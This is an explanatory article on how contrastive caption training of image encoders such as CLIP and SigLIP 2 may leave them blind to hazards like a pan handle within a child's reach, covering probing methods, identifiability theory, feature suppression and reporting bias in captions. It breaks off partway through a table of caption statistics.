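# How the supervision behind pretrained perception modules limits which hazards a system can notice

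## What is a pretrained perception module, and how can its contents be tested?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors of numbers. Chatbots that answer questions about photographs usually contain one, as do many systems that steer robots or interpret street scenes. The rest of the system works from these vectors instead of the pixels. Few developers train their own encoder. Most build their system around one that has already gone through pretraining, a first, general stage of training on hundreds of millions or billions of images. The pretrained encoder serves as the system's perception module, and the system inherits any gaps that pretraining left in it.

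Most of these encoders learned from web images and their captions. People who write captions name what a picture shows but seldom mention what in it is dangerous, what somebody is about to do, or who could easily be harmed, because they tend to leave out what seems obvious or beside their point. An encoder trained this way may never have had to represent such things. Experiments can test whether it does so anyway, but they are easy to misread because a missed hazard can have several causes. The encoder's representation may lack the relevant information, contain it in a form that is hard to extract, or contain it in an easily extracted form that the rest of the system doesn't use.

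### What an encoder puts out

Most current encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and mixes information among the vectors over a few dozen layers, so that each final vector describes its own patch in the context of the others. SigLIP 2, from Google DeepMind, is a widely used family of such encoders. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) describes a basic configuration in which an image of 256 × 256 pixels is cut into patches 16 pixels wide, giving a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patch vectors. A pooling head then condenses the grid into one summary vector, using a weighted mixture with learned weights. The encoder's output, whether one vector or a grid, is called the image's embedding.

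The summary vector suits search and sorting, where a program compares a single point with a piece of text. Systems that answer questions or move a robot arm generally discard the pooling head and keep the grid. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), an IBM model for finding document pages, does the same with the 400-million-parameter version of SigLIP 2, whose patch vectors hold 1,152 numbers each, and cuts every page into between 576 and 2,880 patches. The choice can matter a good deal for hazards. A grid of 256 such vectors contains about 295,000 numbers, while the summary vector contains 1,152. A pan handle that covers two or three patches could leave a clear trace in the vectors for those patches and hardly any in the summary, so testing one form of embedding does not establish what the other contains.

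### How an encoder joins a larger system

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It usually has an image encoder, whose output passes through a small network called the projector to a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a typical case. Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP 2 as its encoder, in the 400-million-parameter version by default and in a 300-million-parameter version for the two smallest models. A two-layer projector compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one vector of the same width as the language model's own, so 256 patches become 64 vectors, which are placed alongside the text in the input sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the language model treated these vectors like the embedding of any other token (a word or piece of a word). Qwen3-VL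 also takes patch vectors from three levels of the encoder and adds them into the first three layers of the language model, so detail lost by the encoder's final layer can still reach the language model.

SigLIP 2 is a common choice of encoder and performs well. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked encoders joined to small language models, and SigLIP 2 variants took the first nine places.

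Developers differ on whether to keep training the encoder after adding it to a larger model. A frozen encoder keeps its pretrained weights while other parts train. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 keeps its SigLIP encoder frozen throughout, whereas InternVL3 trains its encoder jointly with the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also describes frozen encoders, with 150 million parameters in the small models and 550 million in the large ones. Qwen first trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then unfroze every part for a little over two trillion more. A frozen encoder can pass on only what it learned in pretraining, while an unfrozen one can still learn a missing feature if the later training data reward it.

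Robots use the same parts. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model extended to output movements. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the usual design. A SigLIP or DINOv2 encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred patch vectors, and a language model processes them together with the instruction. Either the language model then outputs the movements as special tokens, or a separate action module produces them. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) attaches an action module to Alibaba's Qwen3.5. *LM-X* (2026) builds on a backbone with a Qwen-VL front end, and NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.7 also uses a model from the Qwen-VL family. A blind spot in one popular encoder could therefore appear in many machines.

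The action module often gets its only view of the scene from the pretrained perception module. In GR00T N1.7 and in π0.5, another robot model, it receives the camera images only through embeddings from the vision-language part, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) calls that part "a direct bottleneck on downstream action quality". *AR-VLA* (2026) kept both the SigLIP encoder and the language model frozen and trained only the action module. *DINO-WAM* (2026) pairs a robot controller with a frozen DINOv2 encoder and, for comparison, replaces that encoder with SigLIP or V-JEPA 2 while keeping the text encoder, cameras and training objectives the same. Swaps like this are the clearest way to see what an encoder contributes, but the two substitute versions also average the patch vectors down to 16 per camera, which could itself obscure a small hazard.

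*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multimodal models still use a pretrained encoder, but that Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model and some recent models have no encoder at all. In the paper's controlled experiments, an encoder trained from scratch did as well on visual question answering as pretrained ones when total compute was equal. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 replaces its encoder with a single matrix multiplication that feeds image patches straight into the language model, but *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that the model's early and middle layers behave like an encoder. Supervision still matters without a pretrained encoder. In the multimodal training that Brown and colleagues ran, the model was penalized only for mispredicted text, so text still determined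 which visual features were useful to learn.

Developers of closed frontier models mostly do not disclose which encoder they use, or whether they use a separate one. Published comparisons lack even the sizes of these models. The Gemma 4 report leaves the architecture and parameter count of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blank, and *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026) gives exact sizes for six open models but only dashes for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Research on how encoders work internally therefore relies on models with public weights, and we can only guess how far its findings apply to closed models.

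### What training on captions rewards

Contrastive caption training moves an image's embedding closer to the embedding of its own caption and further from those of other captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, made the method standard with CLIP, which they trained at OpenAI on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because the words people put next to a picture vary so much. Matching whole captions to whole images was an easier task, and the network learned it several times faster.

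Training works on batches of N image–caption pairs; for CLIP, N was 32,768. An image encoder turns image i into a summary vector and a text encoder turns caption j into another, both scaled to length one. The similarity $s_{ij}$ is the product of the two vectors, at most 1 when they point the same way. With a temperature $\tau$, a small positive number, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

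The fraction on the left is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from all the captions in the batch. The fraction on the right is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. Training adjusts both encoders to push these probabilities towards 1, where the loss is zero. A low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity. CLIP learns its temperature with its other parameters, starting at 0.07 and never going below 0.01.

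If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the right caption and 0.20 to each of two wrong ones, dividing by a temperature of 0.05 gives 6, 4 and 4. The exponentials are about 403.4, 54.6 and 54.6, which add up to 512.6. The right caption therefore gets a probability of 403.4/512.6, or about 0.79, and the image contributes a loss of −ln 0.79, or about 0.24. If training raises the similarity to the right caption to 0.40, its probability rises to about 0.96. Training therefore pushes the encoder to represent whatever in the image helps distinguish its caption from the others.

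Suppose two photographs of a kitchen both carry the caption "a kitchen", but one shows a clear stove and the other shows a pan on the stove with its handle jutting out over the edge. The two captions have identical embeddings, so any image is equally similar to both. If both pairs fall into the same batch, the probability of the right caption cannot exceed one half for either photograph, however the encoder represents the handle. The other half of the loss, from caption to image, also penalizes unequal scores. If the clear stove scores 0.30 against the shared caption and the jutting handle 0.20, the photographs' probabilities given the caption are 0.88 and 0.12. Each photograph is the right answer once, so the average loss is 1.13, compared with 0.69 if the scores were equal. The loss is therefore lowest when both photographs match "a kitchen" equally well, and any difference between their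 embeddings that doesn't change those scores does not reduce the loss.

More often the two photographs land in different batches. Training then compares each one with its own caption and thousands of captions about other things, so an encoder that gives both kitchens the same vector does as well as one that tells them apart. Real captions are a little more detailed. If one reads "kitchen with white cabinets" and the other "kitchen with oak cabinets", training rewards the encoder for representing the cabinets. It rewards representing the handle only when captions mention the handle or something that goes with it. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of omission selection bias. The missing reward doesn't necessarily erase the handle, because an encoder may keep its outline to help match other pictures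 to other captions.

The same point applies to SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, although it calculates the loss differently. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) replaced the choice among captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for every image–caption pair in the batch, with "yes" for true pairs and "no" for all the rest. They call the assumption behind the "no" labels "usually noisy and imperfect". The two kitchens are an example, since the same words are labelled "yes" for a photograph in one pair and "no" for the same photograph in another.

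Self-supervised training uses images without captions or labels. DINOv2, the best-known example, learned from 142 million images by training a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output, both for whole images and for single patches. This training rewards the model for capturing visual regularities, whether or not anyone would put them into words.

SigLIP 2 combines training on captions with training on images alone, which complicates its use as a test case for caption supervision. Alongside the sigmoid loss, Tschannen and colleagues trained a temporary text decoder to write captions and locate the regions they describe, using the patch grid. For the last fifth of training, they added a student–teacher objective and a task in which the student predicts the features of hidden patches. These two additions train the patch vectors without captions, so a hazard feature found in those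 vectors may not have come from text.

### Danger, intent and vulnerability

"Hazard" covers several things that make quite different demands on an encoder.

| Feature | Meaning | At home | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind-level danger | Danger that follows from what a thing is | A bottle of drain cleaner | A petrol tanker |
| Situational danger | Danger that follows from how ordinary things are arranged or moving | A pan handle within a child's reach | A parked van that hides a crossing from drivers |
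| Intent | What a person or other agent in the scene is about to do | A cook about to lift a full pot off the stove | A pedestrian about to step off the kerb |
| Vulnerability | How easily a person in the scene could come to harm, for instance because of age, disability or position | An elderly man on a stepladder | A wheelchair user in the traffic lane |

Captions can supervise kind-level danger without mentioning danger. The caption "rattlesnake" helps teach an encoder to separate rattlesnakes from garden hoses, and a later stage with information about rattlesnakes can then infer the danger. This doesn't work for situational danger, because a caption may mention the kitchen, the pan and the toddler but omit the distance between the toddler and the pan's handle. Intent concerns what happens after the photograph, and a still image offers only cues to it, such as where someone is looking or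 how they have placed a foot. Vulnerability depends partly on things that caption writers do name, such as a wheelchair, and partly on position, which they mostly omit.

A scene of a toddler reaching for a pan handle combines situational danger, intent and vulnerability, though no object in view is of a dangerous type. If a capable language model interprets the encoder's output, the embedding may not need to represent the scene as dangerous. It may be enough for it to preserve the cues (handle, edge, child, outstretched arm) from which the language model can infer the danger. Anyone designing a fair test therefore has to specify whether it checks for these cues or for a judgement that the scene is dangerous.

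### The linear probe and its controls

The standard tool for testing what information an encoder's embeddings contain is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on frozen embeddings. A researcher collects images with labels, say "handle juts out" and "handle turned in", runs them through the encoder once and stores the embeddings. For an embedding **f**, the probe computes a score **w**·**f** + b, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant, and labels the image "juts out" if the score is positive. Training sets **w** and b without changing the encoder. Because a weighted sum can do so little on its own, a good result on new images is evidence that the embeddings already contained information about the handle's position.

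A probe has to be tested on new images, because its accuracy on the training images is not evidence of what a vector contains. A probe on a vector of 1,152 numbers has 1,153 adjustable values, so it can almost always separate several hundred training images perfectly, even if their labels are random.

A grid of patch vectors must usually be reduced to a single vector before a probe can use it, and the method of reduction limits what the probe can find. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, averaged all the patch vectors of an image, which discards where things are. For concepts that depend on left and right, they also ran a version that averaged each side of the image separately and joined the two results end to end. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, went further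 and averaged over many photographs of the same kind of object. This is sensible for testing whether a kind of object is edible or dangerous, but it would be useless for situational danger because the jutting handles and the safe ones would be averaged together.

A good score on new images can still mislead, so researchers use several controls. One is to repeat the test on an untrained encoder, a network of the same design with random weights, and credit pretraining only with the margin by which the trained encoder scores higher. The output of a random network still carries information about brightness, colour and coarse texture, which can be enough to predict a feature if, say, most of the dangerous scenes in the collection are dark. Oneata and colleagues ran their probes on a randomly initialised SigLIP, which scored 15 on a chance-corrected scale, compared with 50 for the trained version.

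Scores also need a correction for chance. Theodoridis and colleagues rescale the observed accuracy $a_o$ by the accuracy $a_c$ of pure guessing:

$$a'=\frac{a_o-a_c}{1-a_c}$$

Corrected for chance, an accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 when there are two possible answers and 0.50 when there are five. Negative values are set to zero. Accuracy can also be misleading when a feature is rare. If one image in ten shows a hazard, a probe that always answers "no hazard" is right 90% of the time. Oneata and colleagues therefore report the F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and subtract the score a guesser would get.

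A probe for dangerous animals that is trained and tested on photographs of cobras may have learned to recognise cobras rather than danger. The remedy is to test on categories left out of training, for instance by training on cobras and wolves and testing on scorpions. Oneata and colleagues did this with ten different splits of their object kinds for every attribute. They warn that it does not remove every shortcut. A probe for "tastes good" may succeed by detecting food, and their probes tended to do better on attributes whose positive examples fell mostly within one broad category. A probe for "dangerous" might similarly just detect weapons and large animals.

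Matched pairs deal with this more directly. A matched pair is two images that differ only in the feature under test, so a probe cannot rely on background, lighting or object type. Such photographs are hard to find. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered theirs in CARLA, a driving simulator, to test four concepts (presence, count, spatial relationship and orientation). They could show the same street with and without a pedestrian, or with the pedestrian facing left and then right, at distances from 5 to 50 metres. For most of the concepts, they also tested the probes in a simulated town not used in training. Simulation allows this control but makes the images less realistic. None of the four concepts is itself a hazard, though the way a pedestrian faces is a plausible cue to intent.

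Small test sets also make sampling error large. Suppose a probe classifies 60 out of 100 test images correctly, where guessing would get 50. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/100}$, or about 0.049, and a 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 50% to 70%. The result is compatible with a feature that is weakly readable and very nearly compatible with one that is not readable at all. Narrowing the range to three percentage points either way would take about 1,000 test images. Theodoridis and colleagues had 50 test images per class, so 100 for a two-way concept at a given distance. They report that accuracy varied by only 0.02 on average over ten repetitions, but the repetitions share the same test images, so this variation reflects only chance differences in fitting the probe. Middling scores need more caution than scores near the ceiling, where the range is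 narrower. For 95 right out of 100, it is about 89% to 98%.

### Present, readable and used

A feature is present in an embedding if some procedure, however complicated, could recover it. It is linearly readable if a weighted sum of the embedding's values can recover it. The system uses the feature if changing that feature alone would change the system's output or actions.

An embedding can contain information that a linear probe fails to recover. The failure shows only that a weighted sum of the numbers given to the probe did not suffice. The information may sit in a non-linear combination of those numbers, or in the spatial pattern that averaging destroyed, and a language model with dozens of non-linear layers can detect patterns that a linear probe cannot. Oneata and colleagues acknowledge that their probes would miss such attributes and that they had too few examples to train anything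 more flexible. Theodoridis and colleagues say that by "absent" they mean "not linearly encoded". Strict absence is very hard to demonstrate. Strict presence is easy to show, since almost any change to the pixels moves the embedding a little, but a system needs a difference that is consistent from scene to scene and large enough to stand out from everything else that varies.

A probe's success also does not show that the language model downstream can use the information, because the probe was trained to find it with hundreds of labelled examples and the language model was not. Brown and colleagues found that longer pretraining raised the accuracy of a linear probe for object categories from 80.4% to 84.4% but did not improve answers to questions about images. Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish perceptual failure, where the information is not linearly encoded in the model's activations,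 from cognitive failure, where it is linearly encoded but the model still answers wrongly. They probe every stage from the encoder to the last layer of the language model. The linear probe is a much stricter test at that last layer, because only one linear step separates the activations there from the choice of the next word. Information that is not linearly readable at that point can no longer affect the answer.

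To show that a system uses a feature, a researcher has to intervene on it. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* describes corrupting the image vectors at successive depths of a model and recording where this stops degrading the output. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the answers depended strongly on those vectors up to layer 22, about the middle of the network. Theodoridis and colleagues likewise checked that the directions their probes had learned influence the model's answers. In the kitchen example, a researcher would shift the embedding along the direction that separates jutting handles from safe ones, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the system's warning changes.

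## Why would an encoder lose what captions leave out?

Contrastive caption training does not reward an encoder for representing details that captions never mention, such as a jutting pan handle. Theoretical work on image–text training goes further and finds that, under idealised conditions, the best possible encoder retains only what an image shares with its caption. This makes a blind spot for hazards plausible, although encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP 2 only partly meet these conditions.

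### What an image shares with its caption

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul et al., 2023) models an image and its caption as products of the same hidden factors. Some factors, such as the kind of object, always match between the two. Others match only loosely, because the text gives a noisy version of them. The rest affect only the image, such as the direction of the light, or only the text, such as the choice of phrasing. The paper proves that encoders minimising an idealised version of the contrastive loss produce embeddings that depend only on the factors that always match, and that those factors can be recovered from the embeddings as a group.

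The idealised loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-g(t)\rVert-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(f(x))+H(g(t))\right]$$

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, g(t) is the embedding of its caption t, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs. The first term is the distance between the two embeddings. The entropy H measures how widely and evenly embeddings spread out, so subtracting it rewards spread.

The two photographs captioned "a kitchen" can both be at zero distance from their caption only if they share its embedding, so their embeddings must leave out the handle. The encoders could also reach zero distance by giving every image and caption the same embedding, but the entropy term penalises that heavily. The loss is lowest when the encoders capture everything that varies together in the image and the caption, and nothing else.

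To test this, they rendered scenes with a single coloured object, such as a cow or a teapot, under a spotlight. The captions always gave the object's shape and position. They gave its colour only roughly, using the nearest name from a randomly chosen palette, and never mentioned the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour. After training, the researchers tried to predict every factor from the image embeddings with non-linear methods, which can detect information a linear probe misses. Shape and position were easy to predict unless the embedding had fewer than three or four numbers. Colour was partly predictable when the embedding had spare capacity. The encoder had mostly discarded the three unmentioned factors, however large its embedding. Rotation is the closest of these to the kitchen example, where the danger depends on which way the pan points.

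They also ran numerical simulations and scored the predictions by R², the share of a factor's variance that a prediction explains. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Predictions scored 0.00 for factors that only one side contained. They also scored 0.00 for loosely shared factors that were independent of the fully shared ones, but up to 0.89 for those that depended on them.

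### Omitted and altered details

Cai and colleagues model the captions in more detail. A caption can omit a variable, such as a cat's size, or alter one, for example by calling a black cat red. They prove that minimising the same idealised loss produces embeddings that depend only on variables the captions include and never alter.

Encoders lose the variables that captions alter for much the same reason as those that captions omit. If captions sometimes call a black cat red, encoders that track colour will place some images away from their own captions, and only encoders that ignore colour can match every pair exactly. In the theorem, any chance of alteration is enough for the encoder to lose the variable. Real encoders clearly tolerate some errors, since CLIP learned to recognise colours and objects from web captions that contain many mistakes. Collecting more data does not help in the idealised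 setting, because the optimum stays the same as long as the captions omit and alter the same things.

The revised version of the paper weakens the other half of the result, the guarantee that the encoder keeps the variables that captions reliably state. It constructs an encoder that reaches the minimum of the loss but gives several quite different scenes the same embedding. The guarantee is therefore only local. A small change in a stated variable changes the embedding, but two distant values may share the same one. The conclusion that the encoder loses omitted variables still holds.

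Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In simulations with ten independent variables, R² was close to 1 for variables that the simulated captions stated and close to 0 for those they omitted. They also used real photographs of objects, in which properties such as colour, shape, size and camera height vary independently. Classifiers could generally predict a property from the image embedding if the training captions had included it, but did poorly if the captions had left it out. When captions gave only the colour, widening the embedding from one number to four did not recover the other properties.

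An encoder can still retain some information about a variable that captions omit if that variable is correlated with ones they mention. In one simulation, captions omitted two of ten correlated variables, and the image embeddings still predicted both with an R² of about 0.64. In a set of rendered scenes, an object's colour depended partly on its position. Once captions gave the object's horizontal position, colour became partly predictable from the embedding, although no caption named a colour.

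They also tested two OpenCLIP models, which follow CLIP's design and were trained on 400 million captioned web images. For photographs of 146 concepts in 15 groups, the models had to pick the closest concept name within each group. The models did better on animals and objects, which captions mention often, than on emotions and character traits, which captions rarely mention. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it. Animals are also easier to recognise than emotions, and it is doubtful whether trait labels such as "evil" and "cheater" correspond to anything visible. The trait concepts had only 15 to 29 photographs each, compared with 65 to 124 for animals. The researchers say that the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions.

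### Where the theorem and real training differ

| In the theorem | In a web-trained encoder |
|---|---|
| Captions omit the same variables every time | A caption may mention a feature that most others omit |
| The embedding has exactly as many numbers as there are reliably stated variables | The embedding has hundreds of numbers or more, whatever the captions contain |
| All variables are continuous | Many features are discrete, such as whether a child is present |
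| Training reaches the best possible value of the idealised loss on unlimited data | Training stops after a finite number of steps on a different loss |

Cai and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They note that the idealised loss and the real one may have different minimisers, and they leave random omission to future work. Random omission is probably the most important gap for hazards, because some captions do mention danger.

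In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) trained five models on images of digits that varied in colour, thickness and other properties. Each model's captions always mentioned one particular property and a random selection of the others. In every model, the similarity between images came to depend mainly on the property that its captions always mentioned.

Whether an encoder keeps a feature depends on how often captions mention it when it is present, which can differ a lot from how often the word occurs overall. Most of the 98 pretrained models that Schrodi and colleagues examined were biased towards objects over attributes such as colour, even though attribute words were more common in the web captions they counted. Their explanation is that a caption usually names the main object but only a few of its many attributes. An encoder that cannot predict which attributes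 the caption will mention performs best if it represents the unlikely ones with fewer dimensions or at a smaller scale.

Under this account, a rarely mentioned hazard will be weakly represented in the embedding, whereas under the theorem it would be lost completely. Weakly represented features can still be useful. Models with less bias towards objects were not clearly better at recognising attributes, and models that were better at recognising objects tended to be better at recognising attributes too.

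### Shared and unique information

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, measure the loss in bits. For a task Y, such as deciding whether a scene contains a hazard, they split what the image X₁ and the caption X₂ together reveal into three parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=S+U_1+U_2$$

S is the information that the image and the caption share, U₁ is unique to the image and U₂ is unique to the caption.

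Suppose that half of all images show a pan, and that a hazard is present in 30% of those and in 2% of the rest. Captions mention every pan but never a hazard, while the image itself settles whether there is one. Overall, 16% of images contain a hazard. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability p is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which gives 0.63 bits for p = 0.16. Once we know whether there is a pan, the average uncertainty is ½H(0.30) + ½H(0.02), or 0.51 bits. The caption therefore supplies 0.12 bits, which is S, and the other 0.51 bits are available only from the image.

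Liang and colleagues prove that if embeddings contain only shared information about a task, they lose exactly U₁ + U₂, the "uniqueness gap". In the pan example, this is about four fifths of what the image reveals about the hazard. But their own measurements suggest that the assumption of only shared information is too strict. They generated artificial data from three random vectors of 50 numbers each, one shared by both sides and one unique to each side. Standard contrastive training still kept about 4 bits of each unique vector, compared with about 12 bits of the shared one.

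### Easy features can crowd out harder ones

An encoder may fail to learn a hazard even when captions mention it. Training only requires the encoder to tell the right caption from the others in the batch, and easy clues are often enough. If a caption reads "toddler reaching for a pan on the stove", the encoder can usually match it to the image from the toddler, the pan and the stove. The direction of the child's arm adds little unless the batch contains another toddler near a stove. Researchers call it feature suppression when a model learns the easy features of its data and neglects harder ones.

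Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an extreme case in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They pasted a number onto each training photograph and added the same number to its captions, so a model could match every pair by the number alone. When tested with the numbers in place, the models matched photographs with captions perfectly. Without the numbers, a small model trained from scratch scored zero, and a fine-tuned CLIP did worse than it had before fine-tuning. The small model had learned nothing useful from the descriptions in the captions, even though these were still complete.

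Adding numbers to only the photographs or only the captions did not harm CLIP, so the damage came from the easy match between the two numbers, not from clutter. Real captions rarely contain such a perfect clue to their photograph, and the training sets were small, so suppression should be milder in web-scale pretraining.

The design adapts one from *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020), which overlaid digits on photographs to make two features compete in training on images alone. For that kind of training, *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that an easy but irrelevant feature can suppress a useful one when the embedding has too few dimensions. In its experiments, larger embeddings reduced this suppression.

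Temperature also affects which features an encoder learns. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), encoders trained at a high temperature represented colour well but shape and texture poorly, while a low temperature, combined with more weight on hard-to-distinguish images, had the opposite effect. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) proposes training in stages, so that each stage picks up features the earlier ones missed. These methods could help with hazards that captions mention but encoders neglect, but they help much less with hazards that captions leave out, because the training signal still comes from the text.

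### What a pan reveals about a hazard

An encoder that never represents a hazard can still appear to detect it. Take the pan example again, with 1,000 images:

| | Hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Pan | 150 | 350 |
| No pan | 10 | 490 |

Suppose an encoder encodes only whether an image contains a pan. At best, a probe trained on its embeddings to find hazards can give every image with a pan the same score and every other image a lower one.

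A common measure of such scores is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hazardous images flagged against the share of safe images wrongly flagged, as the alarm threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous image scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

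There are 160 × 840 = 134,400 ways to pair a hazardous image with a safe one. The hazardous image scores higher in 150 × 490 = 73,500 of them, where it has a pan and the safe image doesn't. In 150 × 350 + 10 × 490 = 57,400 pairs, both images have a pan or neither does, so they tie. The AUC is therefore

$$\frac{73{,}500+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 57{,}400}{134{,}400}\approx 0.76$$

Among the 500 images with pans, every hazardous image gets the same score as every safe one, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. The overall AUC of 0.76 is therefore not evidence that the encoder detects hazards to some extent, though a researcher could easily read it that way. An alarm built on this encoder would catch 150 of the 160 hazards by going off at every pan, but 350 of its 500 warnings would be false, and it would keep going off even after someone turned the handle inwards.

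The same effect explains the R² of 0.64 that Cai and colleagues found for omitted variables. Under their theorem, the encoder's representation can depend on an omitted variable only through the stated ones, but a probe can still predict the omitted variable if it correlates with them. That prediction works only if the correlation also holds where the system is used. If hazards in some workplace were equally common with and without pans, the same encoder's overall AUC there would be 0.5.

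Real encoders represent many things besides pans. If captions also mention toddlers and stoves, and hazards are more common where these appear together, a probe could score above 0.5 even among images with pans, without any information about the handle. A test has to hold all these other features constant, as a matched pair does.

### Why real encoders may keep more

The real loss is more tolerant than the idealised one. It depends only on the products between image and caption embeddings, so a feature can sit in a direction that no caption uses. Let **v** be such a direction, with length one and at right angles to every caption embedding. Let **u** be an image embedding of length one that is also at right angles to **v**. Now suppose the encoder outputs

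$$\mathbf{f}=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,\mathbf{u}+\varepsilon h\,\mathbf{v}$$

where h is 1 if the handle juts out and −1 if it doesn't, and ε is a small number such as 0.1. The new embedding still has length one. Its product with any caption embedding **t** is $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$ times **u**·**t**, whichever way the handle points. If the temperature shrinks by the same factor, every probability stays the same, and so does the loss. A linear probe could nevertheless read the handle's position perfectly from the direction **v**.

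An encoder that keeps the handle can therefore reach the same loss as one that drops it, if the embedding has a spare dimension. In the small experiments described above, spare dimensions did little to preserve features that captions never mentioned, so they are not enough on their own. But those encoders had only a handful of shapes and colours to learn. A web-trained encoder has to match captions about thousands of kinds of things, and outlines and positions are far more useful for that.

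Training also starts from a random network, whose output already carries some visual information. Removing that information takes training steps, and the real loss may only weakly favor removing it. A finite training run can therefore end with traces of many features the captions don't mention.

The theorems also apply only to the embedding that training compares with the caption, which in CLIP and SigLIP is the summary vector. Earlier layers probably have to represent a pan's edges and their positions for the encoder to recognise the pan at all. The last layers and the pooling head can discard these details, but the patch vectors and intermediate layers, which many larger systems use, may still contain them. Daunhawer et al. and Cai et al. probed only the final embeddings of their own small encoders, so their experiments don't show how much detail survives in patch vectors or intermediate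 layers. The theory gives the strongest reason to expect hazard information to be missing in systems that search or sort images by the summary vector, and a much weaker reason in systems that read the whole grid of patch vectors.

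## How often do captions mention danger, intent or vulnerability?

Nobody appears to have measured how often captions mention a hazard when the image shows one. Researchers have counted some of the words needed to describe a hazard, such as those for what is missing or what happens next, and found very few of them in web captions.

### Why people leave things out

Reporting bias is people's tendency to omit what is obvious or beside their point when they describe something. It first drew attention in research on text. People write "people murder" more often than "people breathe" because everyone already knows that people breathe. A language model trained on such text can wrongly rate murder as more common than breathing.

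*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) explains the bias in captions with the philosopher Paul Grice's (1975) maxims of conversation. Cooperative speakers give only as much information as the listener needs (Quantity), say only what they have evidence for (Quality), keep to the point (Relevance) and avoid obscurity (Manner). Under a photograph of a boy throwing a ball, hardly anyone would add that the ball will fall, because it is too obvious and the writer has not seen it happen. Nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of a dog and a cat. Caption writers also tend to avoid "a cat left of a dog", because it suggests that the cat's position matters and doesn't make clear whose left is meant.

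The maxims discourage mention of hazards in the same way. A parent who posts a photograph of a toddler in the kitchen, with a pan handle sticking out nearby, might write "helping with dinner". The handle is irrelevant to that caption, and saying that the pan could fall would be a guess. If the parent had noticed the handle, they would probably have turned it in before taking the picture.

People also write captions to answer an unspoken question, which linguists call the question under discussion. In a family album, the question is roughly who was there and what they were doing. A safety inspector would want to know what could go wrong, so a caption written for an inspector would mention the handle first, but few people put photographs on the web for that purpose.

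Captions often omit even plain objects. An early measurement in *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) used 500 photographs in which annotators had labelled nearly everything visible. The photographs had an average of 8.04 main objects, and the captions named an average of 2.7 of them.

### Words for what is near, missing or next

Kamath and colleagues predicted from Grice's maxims that captions would rarely support spatial reasoning, counting, negation or temporal reasoning. They then searched training corpora for keywords for each skill, such as "left of" and "under" for spatial reasoning, "before" and "after" for temporal reasoning, and "not" for negation. Many matches were irrelevant ("jeans under $25"), so they checked 100 matches by hand for each skill and corpus, then multiplied the raw match rate by the share that described something visible in the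 image.

The table gives each estimate as a percentage of the text in the corpus, with the raw keyword rate in brackets. LAION-2B consists of web images with their alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. COCO is a set of photographs captioned by paid annotators. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are vision-language models with public training data.

| Corpus | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
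|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 (0.3) | 1.7 (8.8) | 0.1 (0.8) | 0.2 (0.9) |
| COCO | 3.7 (3.7) | 10.4 (10.8) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 (5.8) | 6.0 (12.4) | 1.4 (5.2) | 0.6 (1.7) |
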